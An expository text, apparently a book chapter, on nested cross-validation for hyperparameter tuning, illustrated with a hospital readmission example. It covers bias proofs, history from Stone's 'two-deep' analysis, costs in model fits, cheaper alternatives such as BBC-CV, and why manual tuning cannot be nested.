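$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{nested}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{D':\,|D'|=160}\big[\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_{\hat\lambda(D'),D'})\big]$$

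The five training sets overlap heavily, so the fold results are not independent. This affects how much their average varies, but not its expectation, which is the same as that of each fold result.

The tuning score is biased because the tree is not fixed before the test. The winning configuration depends on the scores in all the folds, including the fold under test. If three of the test patients had stayed at home instead of coming back, another leaf size might have won. The model therefore depends on its test patients as well as its training patients, so its test patients are not like future ones, who have no influence on which model is chosen.

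For the proof to hold, the inner loop only has to stay within the 160 patients. The best inner score is as optimistic as any other tuning score. If no feature were related to readmission and half of all patients were readmitted, the lowest of 60 independent error rates on 160 patients would average about 41%. The program would choose a useless tree because of that score, but the tree would be wrong for half of the 40 new patients on average, so the nested estimate would correctly average 50%.

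For the same reason, the nested estimate includes any performance lost to a poor search. If the inner loop uses a single noisy holdout and often picks a bad configuration, those configurations tend to perform poorly on the outer held-out patients, and the resulting estimate is correct for the pipeline as run.

In simulations on pure noise, the nested estimates in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* stayed at chance level for every sample size. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* applied penalised regression to simulated data with real signal, and compared estimates from inner and nested cross-validation with results on an external test set. The inner cross-validation gave c statistics that were too high, especially when the signal was weak or the sample was small. Adding an outer five-fold loop brought them closer to the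 external result.

### Why "almost" unbiased

Varma and Simon called the nested estimate "almost unbiased", and many later papers repeat the phrase. The remaining bias makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, as in simple cross-validation, because it is based on tuning and training with 160 patients, while the final model uses 200. Tuning also becomes more reliable with more data, which adds to the pessimism. Tsamardinos and colleagues expect the largest pessimism with small samples and rare outcomes.

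Varma and Simon distinguish this inherent bias, which can raise or lower the error estimate, from selection bias, which comes from picking the lowest score and always makes the error look smaller. A tuning score contains both, so the pessimism from smaller training sets offsets some of the optimism from selection. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that analysts cannot tell beforehand which will be larger, although with many folds and many configurations it is the optimism. Nesting removes the selection bias but not the inherent bias.

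In two of Varma and Simon's results, the nested estimate was puzzlingly higher than the true error. They held out one of 40 samples at a time in the outer loop and tuned on the other 39. For the support vector machine, on data with ten informative genes, the nested estimate averaged 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. For shrunken centroids, on data without any signal, it averaged 54.2% against a true error of 50.0%. They attributed both gaps to the one missing training sample.

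That explanation cannot be right for the data without signal, where a classifier is wrong half the time however many samples it trains on. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) describes a more likely cause. Varma and Simon always generated 20 samples of each class. Removing one sample from class A leaves 19 of A and 20 of B, so the held-out sample always belongs to the class with fewer training samples. A classifier that leans towards the more common class will then be wrong more than half the time.

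Austin and colleagues found that, on random data, a penalised logistic regression had an average c statistic of 0.23 under leave-one-out, when 0.5 is the correct value. Random forests and nearest neighbours, whose predictions are pulled less towards the training average, scored 0.48. Even with tuning in an inner loop, scores stayed below chance as long as the outer loop left out one case at a time. They returned to chance when Austin and colleagues also removed one random training case of the class opposite to the held-out one, which gives every training set the same class balance.

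These results are consistent with the proof because neither experiment meets its assumptions. With exactly 20 samples per class, the class of the held-out sample follows from the other 39, so it is not independent of them. Austin and colleagues pooled the predictions from all folds into one c statistic, which compares patients whose predictions came from different models and is not an average of individual losses.

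The hospital can avoid the problem by giving each fold the same share of readmitted patients. If 50 of the 200 were readmitted, each fold of 40 gets ten of them, and the balance of the training data is the same in every round. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, exact balancing brought the average back to 0.50. When the fold size did not allow it, as with folds of five and an outcome in 10% of cases, the average stayed below 0.45.

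### What the analyst must get right

The proof assumes that the held-out patients have no influence on the model before the test. Varma and Simon therefore require every step of building the classifier to be repeated in each round, including selecting features and choosing the type of classifier. An analyst who codes the loops by hand can break this rule at many points. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents a Python tool that fills in missing values, rescales, selects features and tunes hyperparameters separately on each outer training part, so the structure of the code guarantees the separation.

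Researchers disagree about whether steps that ignore the outcome can use the test cases. Krstajic and colleagues consider it acceptable to drop columns with almost no variation before making the folds, while Baygin and colleagues want every data-dependent operation to exclude the test cases. The disagreement hardly matters for near-constant columns, since a column that has the same value for nearly all 200 patients will be nearly constant in any 160 of them. But selecting columns by their relation to the outcome belongs inside the loop under both rules.

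Independence also depends on what one row of the data represents. If the hospital had one row per admission and some patients were admitted more than once, random folds would put admissions of the same patient in both the training and the test data. The tree could then do well by recognizing individual patients, which would not help it with new patients. Keeping all of a patient's admissions in the same fold prevents this.

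The proof requires this only in the outer loop, but the inner loop should do the same. Otherwise tuning would favour configurations that are good at recognising patients, such as those with very small leaves, and the outer test would show their poor performance but not correct the choice.

Baygin and colleagues argue that the held-out unit should be whatever will be new when the model is used. Two eyes of the same patient belong in the same fold, and a claim about new hospitals requires holding out whole hospitals. The 200 patients all come from one hospital, so no split can show how the tree would perform at other hospitals. If the wrong unit is held out, repeating the cross-validation with new random folds gives a more stable estimate, but still of the wrong quantity.

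Finally, the outer loop protects against selection bias only if nobody revises the pipeline in response to its result. Suppose the hospital sees 28.5%, adds a feature, reruns the nested procedure, gets 27%, and continues this way through ten versions before reporting the lowest estimate. Each estimate was fair when it came out, but the reported one is biased downward because it was chosen for being the lowest. If the features were useless and the ten estimates independent, the lowest would average 44.6% instead of 50%, as in the earlier calculation for ten configurations and 200 patients. Successive versions of a pipeline usually resemble one another, so the real bias would be smaller.

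### From "two-deep" analysis to nested cross-validation

Nested resampling is older than the machine learning methods it is now commonly used with. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a prediction method and using it to assess how well the chosen method predicts. To assess a method chosen by cross-validation, he left out one observation, repeated the entire choice on the rest by leave-one-out cross-validation, and then predicted the omitted observation.

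Stone called this a "two-deep" analysis. Even for his simple example, a straight-line prediction, he found the formula "hopelessly complex" and left the calculation to a computer. He also noted that leaving out one case measures performance with $n-1$ observations, but thought this conservatism might be worth accepting for a more realistic figure. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence".

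The terminology has caused confusion ever since. Stone used "double-cross" for choosing a model in two stages, for example first the number of variables and then their weights. Krstajic and colleagues found that later authors used "double cross-validation" both for this and for nested assessment, although the first produces a model and the second produces an error estimate. Readers have to check which procedure a study used.

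Nested cross-validation became a common recommendation only when biologists began to build classifiers from thousands of genes and a few dozen patients. Varma and Simon credit a similar method to a 2003 paper by Iizuka and colleagues on the recurrence of liver cancer. Tsamardinos and colleagues had used it since 2005 and could not find out who named it. They note that the early work appeared in bioinformatics, where samples are small and the bias is large. Krstajic and colleagues later compared the definitions and concluded that Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation is the same as Stone's assessment of a cross-validated choice. Varma and Simon's 2006 paper added a demonstration of how wrong the estimate can be without nesting.

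### Choosing a classifier without the outer loop

The strongest case against routine nesting comes partly from Gavin Cawley, who co-wrote the 2010 study of overfitting in model selection that helped to establish the problem. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2021), Jacques Wainer and Cawley considered a practitioner who wants to pick the best of several algorithms for one data set.

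To choose between algorithms, a practitioner can use flat cross-validation, which means tuning each algorithm and picking the one with the best tuning score, or compute a nested estimate for each algorithm and compare those. The tuning scores are all too optimistic, but if the bias is about the same for every algorithm, both methods pick the same one and the extra computation for nested resampling doesn't improve the choice.

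Wainer and Cawley tested this on 115 real two-class data sets with 12 algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Each algorithm had one to three hyperparameters to tune. They split every data set in half six times. On one half, they ran five-fold flat cross-validation and nested cross-validation with five folds in each loop, and recorded which algorithm each procedure picked. They then tuned and trained the picked algorithms on that half and measured their accuracy on the other.

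The comparison covered all 12 algorithms and, separately, a shortlist of three that generally perform best: random forests, support vector machines with a radial kernel, and gradient boosting.

| Comparison | Flat and nested picked the same algorithm | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, accuracy | 71% | 33% |
| Three algorithms, c statistic | 76% | 33% |
| Three algorithms, F1 score | 78% | 33% |
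| All 12 algorithms, accuracy | 62% | 8% |
| Three algorithms, 32 data sets with at least 2,000 cases | 80% | 33% |
| All 12 algorithms, the same 32 data sets | 71% | 8% |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Flat and nested selection chose different algorithms in a sizeable minority of runs. To judge how much accuracy the flat choice lost, Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy with a threshold for each data set. They measured the gap between each chosen algorithm's nested estimate and its accuracy on the unseen half of the data, and used the smaller of the two gaps as the threshold. The median threshold was 0.4 percentage points and the mean was 0.9. The differences in accuracy were significantly smaller than these thresholds, both for the shortlist and for all 12 algorithms.

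Always using a random forest, without comparing algorithms, gave losses above the threshold, so the comparison was sensitive enough to detect a worse strategy.

A threshold built this way measures noise, however, and on one data set it reached 8 points. A smaller loss might still matter to a clinician, even if a study of that size could not reliably detect it. The results are better evidence that flat selection is good enough on average than that it is safe for any particular small data set.

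Wainer and Cawley are less confident in their findings when the algorithms differ a lot in their number of hyperparameters. They cite the flexible kernel method that overfitted in Cawley and Talbot's experiments, and name XGBoost, which has many hyperparameters, as another doubtful case. Automated tools such as Auto-WEKA use flat cross-validation to select both the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and Wainer and Cawley think their results only partly support this practice.

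Wainer and Cawley also restrict the finding to practitioners. A scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another needs the whole ranking, and the two procedures ranked the algorithms differently. Nested estimates put random forests first, with an average rank of 3.4 over all the data sets, and gradient boosting third (4.0). Tuning scores put gradient boosting first (3.0) and random forests third (4.0). They suspect that gradient boosting gained from having one more hyperparameter than the other two.

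Even when flat selection picks the right algorithm, its score remains a poor estimate of that algorithm's error. Stone's distinction between choice and assessment already implies this, and Krstajic and colleagues complained in 2014 that researchers tend to report the error found while selecting a model as its assessed performance. Wainer and Cawley also describe the flat estimate as biased and defend it only as a way to choose. If the hospital used tuning scores to choose a tree over logistic regression, the choice might well be right, but the tree's 24% tuning error would still be too low to report.

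When nested estimates are used to choose between algorithms, the lowest estimate is still somewhat too low on average, because it was picked for being lowest. If three algorithms all have a true error of 25%, each nested estimate from the hospital's 200 patients has a standard error of about 3 points. The lowest of three independent estimates would then be about 2.6 points too low on average, and the lowest of 12 about 5 points too low. The real bias is smaller, perhaps half of that, because the estimates share their test patients.

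The clean solution is to treat the algorithm as a hyperparameter, so that the inner loop selects it and the outer loop evaluates the whole selection procedure. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) did this for predictions of hundreds of life outcomes. In each of five outer rounds, it used five inner folds to select the best of many pipelines and the held-out fold only to evaluate that pipeline.

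The outer loop is unnecessary if the analyst fixed every hyperparameter in advance. There is then no search to repeat, so simple resampling gives a fair estimate. It is also unnecessary if the model can be tested on a large group of cases not used in development. Baygin and colleagues say that nesting may add little for a fully specified model tested once on such a group. Varma and Simon accept a large independent validation set as an alternative, though few gene studies have enough samples for one.

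Some analysts skip the outer loop because they expect the bias to be small. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial for health-care researchers, tried several cross-validation schemes on MIMIC-III, a large public collection of intensive-care records. Nesting reduced the optimistic bias, but the tutorial concludes that the gain did not justify the extra programming and computing time. It warns that this may not hold for other clinical data. There is good reason to expect exceptions in small samples, because the worst-case optimism calculated earlier is about five times as large with the hospital's 200 patients as with 5,000.

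## How much computation does nesting take, and what is cheaper?

The cost of nesting is easiest to count in model fits, the number of times the program trains the pipeline on some set of patients. As before, there are $J$ inner and $K$ outer folds, and $C$ is the number of configurations. Tuning trains every configuration once per inner fold and then trains the winner on all the data it has:

$$F_{\text{tuning}}=J\,C+1$$

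Nesting runs that process once for each outer fold, and once more on all the data to produce the final model:

$$F_{\text{nested}}=(K+1)(J\,C+1)$$

The hospital has 60 configurations and five folds in each loop. Tuning alone takes 5 × 60 + 1 = 301 fits, and nesting takes 6 × 301 = 1,806.

Whether 1,806 fits are a burden depends on how long one fit takes. At a hundredth of a second per fit, which is realistic for a small tree, they take 18 seconds. At five seconds per fit they take two and a half hours, and at a day per fit they take almost five years.

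For slow algorithms, nesting adds less time than the number of fits suggests, because the added fits use fewer patients. Baygin and colleagues put the training time of a kernel support vector machine between $n^2$ and $n^3$ for $n$ cases. If it grows as $n^3$, a fit on 128 patients takes about half as long as one on 160, so the nested run takes about 3.6 times as long as tuning alone instead of six times.

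The nested estimate depends partly on how the patients happen to fall into the outer folds, so many analysts repeat the outer loop with new random folds, which takes much more computation. With $R$ repeats, the number of fits becomes $(RK+1)(JC+1)$. The hospital would need 15,351 fits for ten repeats.

*Nested resampling*, a tutorial for tidymodels, a family of R packages for building prediction models, simulates 100 cases and tunes one hyperparameter of a support vector machine over 11 values. The outer loop is ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, which gives 50 splits. The inner loop uses 25 bootstrap samples per split, each drawn with replacement from the training part, and tests on the cases that the draw missed. That makes 1,250 fits per value and 13,750 for all 11, plus 50 outer refits. Ordinary cross-validation on the same outer splits takes 550 fits.

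The nested estimate of the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 2.68, and the ordinary tuning score was 2.63. The error on 100,000 new cases was 2.70, so the extra 13,250 fits brought the estimate 0.05 closer to it. Because the example used a single data set and compared 11 similar settings, there was little room for a setting to score best by luck. The example is therefore more informative about how much computation nesting takes than about its benefit.

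Feature selection inside the loops also adds fits. Barnard's Python tool selects features on 100 bootstrap samples before each search. With its default settings of ten folds in each loop and 100 configurations, it needs 11 × (100 + 1,000 + 1) = 12,111 fits.

### What automated tuning makes possible

Once a program can tune a model, running the search six times takes no more human effort than running it once. Wrappers such as the AutoTuner in mlr3 do this without hand-written loops, and the *mlr Tutorial* (2016) describes one for the older toolkit mlr. The tidymodels tutorial requires the user to write several functions to train, score and average the models. A newer tidymodels package, nestedtune, reruns the search in every outer fold with a single call. A second call builds the final model using the same inner folds, candidate list and selection rule, so the estimate and the model come from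 the same procedure.

Automation also allows the work to run in parallel. No outer fold depends on the result of another, so six processors could tune the hospital's five outer folds and its final model in roughly the time of one tuning run. In nestedtune, the same random seed gives the same result whether the folds run one after another or in parallel.

Memory can limit how many workers run in parallel, because each one holds its own copy of the training data. Barnard's tool therefore runs the outer folds one at a time and spreads only the work inside each fold over several processors.

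The programming is harder when the search includes preprocessing. The leaf size is an argument of one function, but Sauer and colleagues point out that different software packages often implement the different options for a preprocessing step. Some options exist in no package. In their palliative-care example, the analysts had to write their own code for each of several reasonable ways to combine 17 patient ratings into one score. To nest such a search, the analyst has to bundle every option into one pipeline that the program can retrain from scratch, or else repeat each step by hand in every fold. An analyst working by hand may be tempted to preprocess all the data once instead, which leaks information.

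Preprocessing options also multiply the number of configurations. If the hospital added two more yes/no choices, such as whether to log-transform the laboratory values and whether to cap extreme ones, the number of configurations would rise from 60 to 240 and the number of fits from 1,806 to 7,206.

### Cheaper inner loops

The inner and outer loops can use different numbers of folds, and Bischl and colleagues note that analysts can combine any two resampling schemes. The inner loop accounts for nearly all the fits, so it is the natural place to reduce computation. The table shows how several ways of reducing computation would work out for the hospital, assuming that it tunes the final model in the same way as in the outer folds.

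| Procedure | Model fits |
|---|---|
| Tuning alone, five folds | 301 |
| Nested, five inner folds | 1,806 |
| Nested, three inner folds | 1,086 |
| Nested, one inner holdout | 366 |
| Nested, five inner folds, 20 randomly chosen configurations | 606 |
| Nested, same folds in both loops, no model trained twice | 901 |

A rough inner estimate can be good enough because it only has to rank the configurations. Configurations that are hard to tell apart usually have similar true errors, so choosing the wrong one increases the error only slightly.

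Using three inner folds instead of five loses little. Either way, each configuration is tested on all 160 patients in the outer training part, and the main difference is that the models train on about 107 patients instead of 128. *Better Trees* (2018), a study of tuning decision trees, used ten outer folds and three inner ones to save time.

A single inner holdout is riskier for the hospital. If it holds out a fifth of the 160 patients, each score is based on 32 predictions and is more than twice as noisy as a five-fold score. The same design with 10,000 patients would score each configuration on 1,600 patients. Sauer and colleagues consider an inner holdout enough if it finds an adequate configuration in each round, which is much more likely with the larger data set.

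Trying fewer configurations can save even more computation. Baygin and colleagues describe a search over five hyperparameters with four values each, which makes 1,024 configurations. Ten outer and five inner folds then need 51,210 fits, not counting the final tuning. Using three inner folds reduces this to 30,730, but keeping five and trying a random sample of 100 configurations reduces it to 5,010. Random search works well when only a few of the hyperparameters matter, though it can miss a narrow region of good settings. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, might need only 60 configurations per outer fold, or 3,010 fits in total. It has to start afresh in each outer fold, because scores carried over from another fold may come from patients who are now in the test set.

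A program can also avoid training the same model twice. Suppose it reuses the outer folds as inner folds, so that tuning outside fold 1 means holding out folds 2 to 5 in turn. To score a configuration on fold 2, it trains a tree on folds 3, 4 and 5. It needs exactly this tree again when fold 2 is the outer fold and fold 1 is an inner one. The final search on all 200 patients also trains every configuration on every set of four folds, so the outer refits are already done. The count falls to

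$$C\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}+1=60\times 15+1=901$$

or three times the cost of tuning alone. The test remains fair, since no patient in the outer fold influences the choice made in that round. This works only if every fold considers the same list of candidates. Software that draws new inner folds for each outer training part, as mlr does by default, cannot use it.

For a few linear methods, algebra can replace most of the fits, but no such formula exists for the hospital's trees. In ordinary linear regression, the error on patient $i$ of a model trained without that patient is $e_i/(1-h_{ii})$, where $e_i$ is the patient's error in the model trained on everyone and $h_{ii}$ measures how strongly the patient's outcome affects their own prediction in that model. One fit therefore gives the whole leave-one-out score of a configuration. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*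 (2026) uses matrix algebra in a similar way to replace 3,000 fits with one. However, it speeds up a different procedure, also called nested cross-validation, which builds intervals around an error estimate and does not tune anything.

### Dropping poor candidates early

Most configurations in a large search are clearly worse than the current leader after a few folds, so a program can stop training them. Tsamardinos and colleagues trace the idea to "Hoeffding races", which Maron and Moore proposed in 1994, and give their own version. After each fold, their program draws 1,000 bootstrap samples from the predictions so far. It drops any configuration that has a higher loss than the leader in more than 99% of the samples.

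They tested this on data sets drawn from nine machine-learning challenge collections, with 610 configurations and ten folds. With 500 cases, dropping usually made tuning two to five times as fast. On one collection it was almost ten times as fast, which is close to the limit with ten folds. The final models performed as well as those from the full search or nearly so, and the largest average loss was 1.4%.

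With 100 cases or fewer, the losses reached 9%. The program often discarded more than 95% of the configurations after the first one or two folds, based on only two to ten predictions per fold. Tsamardinos and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions. The hospital's folds hold 40 patients each, so it could start dropping configurations after the second fold, which would at best cut a 301-fit search to 124 fits.

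Like the rest of tuning, dropping has to stay inside each outer training part.

### Correcting the tuning score without an outer loop

Other methods skip the outer loop and estimate the optimism from the tuning run itself. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small rehearsal of the whole selection. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the overall winner and $e_k(\lambda)$ the error of configuration $\lambda$ on fold $k$. Their estimate of the optimism is

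$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[e_k(\hat\lambda)-\min_{\lambda}e_k(\lambda)\Big]$$

The second term is the error of the configuration that did best on that fold alone. The difference between the two terms shows how much lower a configuration's error looks when it is chosen on the same cases used to score it.

Suppose the hospital's winning configuration makes 11, 8, 13, 6 and 10 errors on the five folds, 48 in all, for a tuning score of 24%. The best configuration for each fold, which may differ between folds, makes 9, 7, 11, 5 and 9 errors, or 41 in all. The correction is the difference, 7 errors in 200 or 3.5 points. The hospital would add this to the tuning score and report 27.5%. The correction takes no fits beyond the 301 for tuning.

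The correction did well on a cancer data set with 4,718 genes. Tibshirani and Tibshirani repeatedly tuned a classifier on half of the 128 samples and tested it on the other half. The average test error was 7.8%, and the average corrected estimate was 7.3%. In simulations with 40 cases, 1,000 features and no signal, the correction raised the average error estimate for shrunken centroids from 38.4% to 51.1%, close to the true 50%. But it raised the estimate for nearest neighbours from 43.0% to 57.7%. With ten folds of four cases each, some configuration usually does well on a fold by luck, so the fold's minimum error is too low and the correction is too large. Using five folds of eight cases lowered the nearest-neighbour estimate to 52.4%.

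In the extreme case of leave-one-out cross-validation, at least one of many configurations will probably predict each held-out case correctly, so the second term is zero and the correction equals the tuning score. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that a score of 70% would become an error rate of 140%. A winner with a tuning score near zero gets almost no correction, however lucky it was. In their simulations, the corrected estimates were still optimistic with 20 or 40 cases, too pessimistic with 60 to 100, and consistently pessimistic with 500 or more. They advise against the method, which is least reliable in the small samples that most need a correction.

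### Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a replacement that does not depend on the size of the folds. Ordinary tuning already produces a prediction for every patient under every configuration, each from a model that did not train on that patient. Their method, bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV), keeps these predictions in a table with one row per patient and one column per configuration. It then repeats the selection many times on resampled rows:

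1. Run ordinary cross-validation for all configurations and store the table of predictions.
2. Draw as many rows as there are patients, at random and with replacement.
3. Find the configuration with the lowest loss on the drawn rows.
4. Compute the loss of that configuration on the rows that the draw missed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and average the losses from step 4.

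The hospital's table has 200 rows and 60 columns. Each draw contains about 126 different patients, and the remaining 74 or so serve as the outer test fold. Steps 2 to 5 use only stored predictions, so the method needs the same 301 fits as tuning alone and produces the same final model.

This method separates selection from evaluation a little less strictly than nesting does. A model that predicts a drawn patient may have trained on some of the patients whom the draw missed, so those patients can slightly influence which configuration wins. In the experiments, however, the estimates were usually pessimistic. One likely reason is that each draw selects a winner from about 126 patients instead of 200, and so picks a slightly worse configuration.

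Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the methods in 196 simulated settings, with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The uncorrected tuning score overstated accuracy by up to 17 points. The nested estimate was almost unbiased. BBC-CV gave estimates 1.3 points lower than nesting on average and 3.4 points lower at worst, with 20 cases. With ten folds, BBC-CV needed about a tenth as many fits as nesting. On the challenge data, both methods had low bias, though nesting overestimated the c statistic by about 0.03 on two of the collections at 40 cases.

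They also say that BBC-CV has a smaller variance than nesting, but the experiments in the 2017 paper compare the two only on average bias. They review two other corrections. A weighted average of all the configurations' error rates sometimes over-corrects, and extrapolation from a fitted learning curve is unstable on small data sets.

The computing time that BBC-CV saves can be used to find a better model. Ten repeats of ordinary cross-validation with new folds take about as much computation as one nested run with ten folds, but they make the scores that choose the configuration less noisy, whereas nesting uses the extra fits only for evaluation. With 40 or more cases, ten repeats of BBC-CV gave final models at least as good as those of the nested procedure on most of the challenge data sets. With repeats, each bootstrap draw has to include or exclude all of a patient's predictions together,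 since they tend to be all right or all wrong.

BBC-CV has limits that nesting does not. It assumes the list of configurations was fixed in advance, because it repeats only the final choice among them, not the search that found them. If Bayesian optimisation proposed the candidates after seeing scores from all 200 patients, the patients left out of a bootstrap draw have already influenced the list, and some optimism can remain. When the measure is the c statistic, BBC-CV pools predictions from models trained on different folds, so their scores have to be on a comparable scale. The published tests cover only yes/no outcomes, and the method's developers ran them. The first two limits don't apply to the hospital, which has 60 fixed configurations and uses an error rate as its measure. BBC-CV would be a reasonable choice there if the trees were slow to train, but the 1,806 trees needed for nesting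 take only seconds.

### When one training run is already expensive

Some models, usually deep neural networks, take so long to train that even 301 fits are infeasible. For these, Baygin and colleagues accept a single split into training, validation and test data, with a few training runs from different random starting points. Sauer and colleagues also accept a permanent holdout when retraining takes too much computation.

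The compromise is easier to defend because projects whose models take a lot of computation to train often have a lot of data. At a true error of 25%, a test set of 10,000 cases gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, against about 3 for the hospital's 200. Rotating the test set would reduce that noise further, but it is already small. A single split still doesn't show how much the result would change with different training data.

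Reusing a test set also inflates the accuracy estimate less when the set is large. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 50 pipelines each have a true accuracy of 86%. The best-scoring one is expected to reach 91.2% on 200 test cases, but only about 86.8% on 10,000.

BBC-CV also works with a single validation split. A team that stored each candidate's predictions on the validation cases can resample those predictions and correct the selected candidate's score without retraining any models.

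Full nesting may also be practical if only part of the model takes a lot of computation. Suppose a network trained earlier on other data turns each medical image into a list of numbers, and the analyst tunes a small classifier on those numbers. The network was not trained on the study's labels, so the program can compute the numbers once and nest only the classifier. If the analyst fine-tunes the network on the study's labels, the program has to repeat that training in every outer fold.

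## Why can manual tuning not be repeated inside the loops?

The hospital's figure of 1,806 fits applies only if a program can run the search six times. Many analysts tune by hand, so there is no search that a program can repeat.

An analyst tuning by hand at the hospital might fill the gaps in the 200 records with the mean, grow a tree with the software's default settings and count its errors on the same 200 patients. The tree misclassifies 44 of them, or 22%. She swaps the mean for the median, and the errors fall to 42. She takes the logarithm of the sodium values, which changes nothing, because a tree uses only the order of the values. She notices that many of the misclassified patients have no blood pressure reading, so she adds a column that marks missing readings, and the errors fall to 37. She lowers the minimum leaf size from 7 to 5, which leaves 33 errors, or 16.5%. She is satisfied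 with this and stops.

Sauer and colleagues call tuning manual when the user reruns the same function with a different configuration each time, instead of passing the whole search to the software as an argument. Nobody writes down the search space, and it can grow along the way, as it did when the analyst thought of the extra column. She stops when she likes the result or runs out of time. Because she changes one setting at a time, she never finds out how the mean would have performed with the smaller leaves.

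Analysts who tune by hand may often score each option on the training data, because this takes only one fit per option and that fit is already the finished model. But this score favours the settings that overfit most. Smaller leaves nearly always lower a tree's training error, so an analyst who relies on this score will move towards leaves that hold a single patient. Cross-validation would be a better guide, but she would still choose each step after seeing results from all 200 patients.

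### What the outer loop would require of the analyst

In the earlier notation, tuning is a function $\hat\lambda$ that turns a data set into a configuration. Nested resampling needs the value of this function on each outer training part, $D_{-1}$ to $D_{-5}$. The manual session produces only $\hat\lambda(D)$ and doesn't provide a way to compute the other values.

The analyst often keeps no record of what she tried. A complete record would help but would not be enough, because on the 160 patients outside fold 1, the mean might beat the median, and the misclassified patients might have something else in common. A colleague could learn from the record what she did when the count fell from 44 to 42, but not what she would have done if it had risen.

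She could tune again by hand on the 160 patients, but she already knows that the column for missing readings helps, and she learned this partly from the 40 patients who are now supposed to be new. Her choices would therefore use information from those 40, and the nested test would no longer be fair.

If an analyst tunes by hand for each outer fold before tuning on the full data set, only the first fold gives an untainted test. To tune for fold 1, she studies the patients in folds 2 to 5, so when she turns to fold 2, she has already seen its patients' outcomes. One person can therefore carry out only one untainted test on a data set.

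Five analysts who have never seen the data could each tune a model for one outer fold. Their average result would be a fair estimate of how well analysts like them do with 160 patients, but every fold adds labour. If a session takes two days, five outer folds and the final model take twelve working days, and with ten repeats of the outer loop the total is 102. Sauer and colleagues also call nested resampling usually infeasible after manual tuning, citing the labour and the steps that analysts forget.

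### Preprocessing as unnoticed tuning

The analyst would probably say that she tuned one hyperparameter, the leaf size, and that the rest was data cleaning. Even users who automate part of their tuning can overlook the part they do by hand. Sauer and colleagues describe a user with three functions, one to preprocess the data, one to tune the algorithm by cross-validation and one to report the training error. Dissatisfied with the error, the user edits the preprocessing function and reruns all three, several times. Each run includes a proper automated search, but the user also searches over preprocessing options by hand, outside the automated search.

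The hospital could make the same mistake with nested cross-validation. If the analyst chooses by hand how to fill gaps and then nests only the choice among 20 leaf sizes, every outer fold uses the filling method she already chose. The estimate corrects for the search over leaf sizes but keeps any optimism from the search over filling methods.

Some preprocessing choices should not depend on the error. Suppose the analyst switches from predicting returns within 30 days to predicting returns within 60 days because the tree predicts those more accurately. The error falls, but the tree now predicts something the doctors did not ask about. Sauer and colleagues recommend that people with subject knowledge make such choices without tuning.

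### An imitation of manual tuning

Sauer and colleagues measured how such habits affect the reported error, using data from COMPANION, a German project on palliative care. The project aimed to build a decision tree that would group patients by the cost of their care. Each of the 1,449 rows describes one phase of a patient's care, such as stable or deteriorating, and the outcome is the average cost per day, with a mean of €49. The features are the type of phase, age, confusion, agitation, a measure of how well the patient can function, and a score built from 17 ratings of symptoms and other problems. COMPANION never produced a model that predicted well enough, so any impressive result on these data is suspect.

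They split the rows at random into halves of 724 and 725. Using only the first half, they built a tree and estimated its error, as an analyst with no other data would. They then measured the tree's error on the second half and compared the two figures. They did this for 50 random splits in each of 96 settings, which combined:

- two algorithms, CART, which chooses the splits that most reduce the squared error, and conditional inference trees, which choose splits by statistical tests;
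- two sample sizes, either all 724 rows of the first half or a random 362 of them;
- two performance measures, root mean squared error (RMSE) in euros per day, and R², the share of the variation in cost that the tree explains;
- twelve pairings of a way to tune with a way to estimate the error.

To imitate manual tuning, they had a program act like a user who leaves the algorithm at its defaults and tries different preprocessing options. The program made five choices in turn: how to build the symptom score, whether to group ages, whether to group levels of functioning, how many of the most expensive phases to drop from training, and how many unanswered ratings to accept. For each choice, it kept the option with the lowest training error before moving on to the next. This took 16 evaluations, compared with 256 for trying every combination.

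A second imitation was modelled on the user with three functions. For each of the 16 preprocessing variants, a program tuned the algorithm with 60 random configurations and ten-fold cross-validation, for 960 configurations in all. For comparison, Sauer and colleagues also ran trees without tuning and two fully automated searches. The first search tried 60 configurations of the algorithm's hyperparameters, and the second tried 210 configurations of the hyperparameters and preprocessing options together.

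Every procedure looked better on its training data than on new data. The table gives the median gap over the 50 splits for CART with 362 rows of data, where the gap was largest. The table's last row gives the largest median gap in any setting with a fully automated search.

| Tuning | Gap in RMSE (euros per day) | Gap in R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 0.184 |
| Preprocessing by hand | 7.39 | 0.253 |
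| Preprocessing by hand, algorithm by program | 4.09 | 0.117 |
| Fully automated | 3.22 at most | 0.035 at most |

The third procedure had a smaller gap than no tuning because cross-validation selected a minimum leaf size above the default of 7 rows, which reduced overfitting.

The gap was big enough that reporting the training R² would have made a nearly useless tree look as good as two published ones. With CART and manual tuning, the median R² on the training data was 0.18 or 0.23, depending on the sample size. Published trees for palliative care in Australia and the UK, which their fields generally considered usable, had values of 0.17 and 0.27. On new data, the best median R² in any setting was 0.074, and the best median RMSE was 42.1, against 43.5 for predicting the average cost for everyone.

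The tuning procedure had no clear effect on the trees' error on new data, and the median R² of 0.074 came from manually tuned trees.

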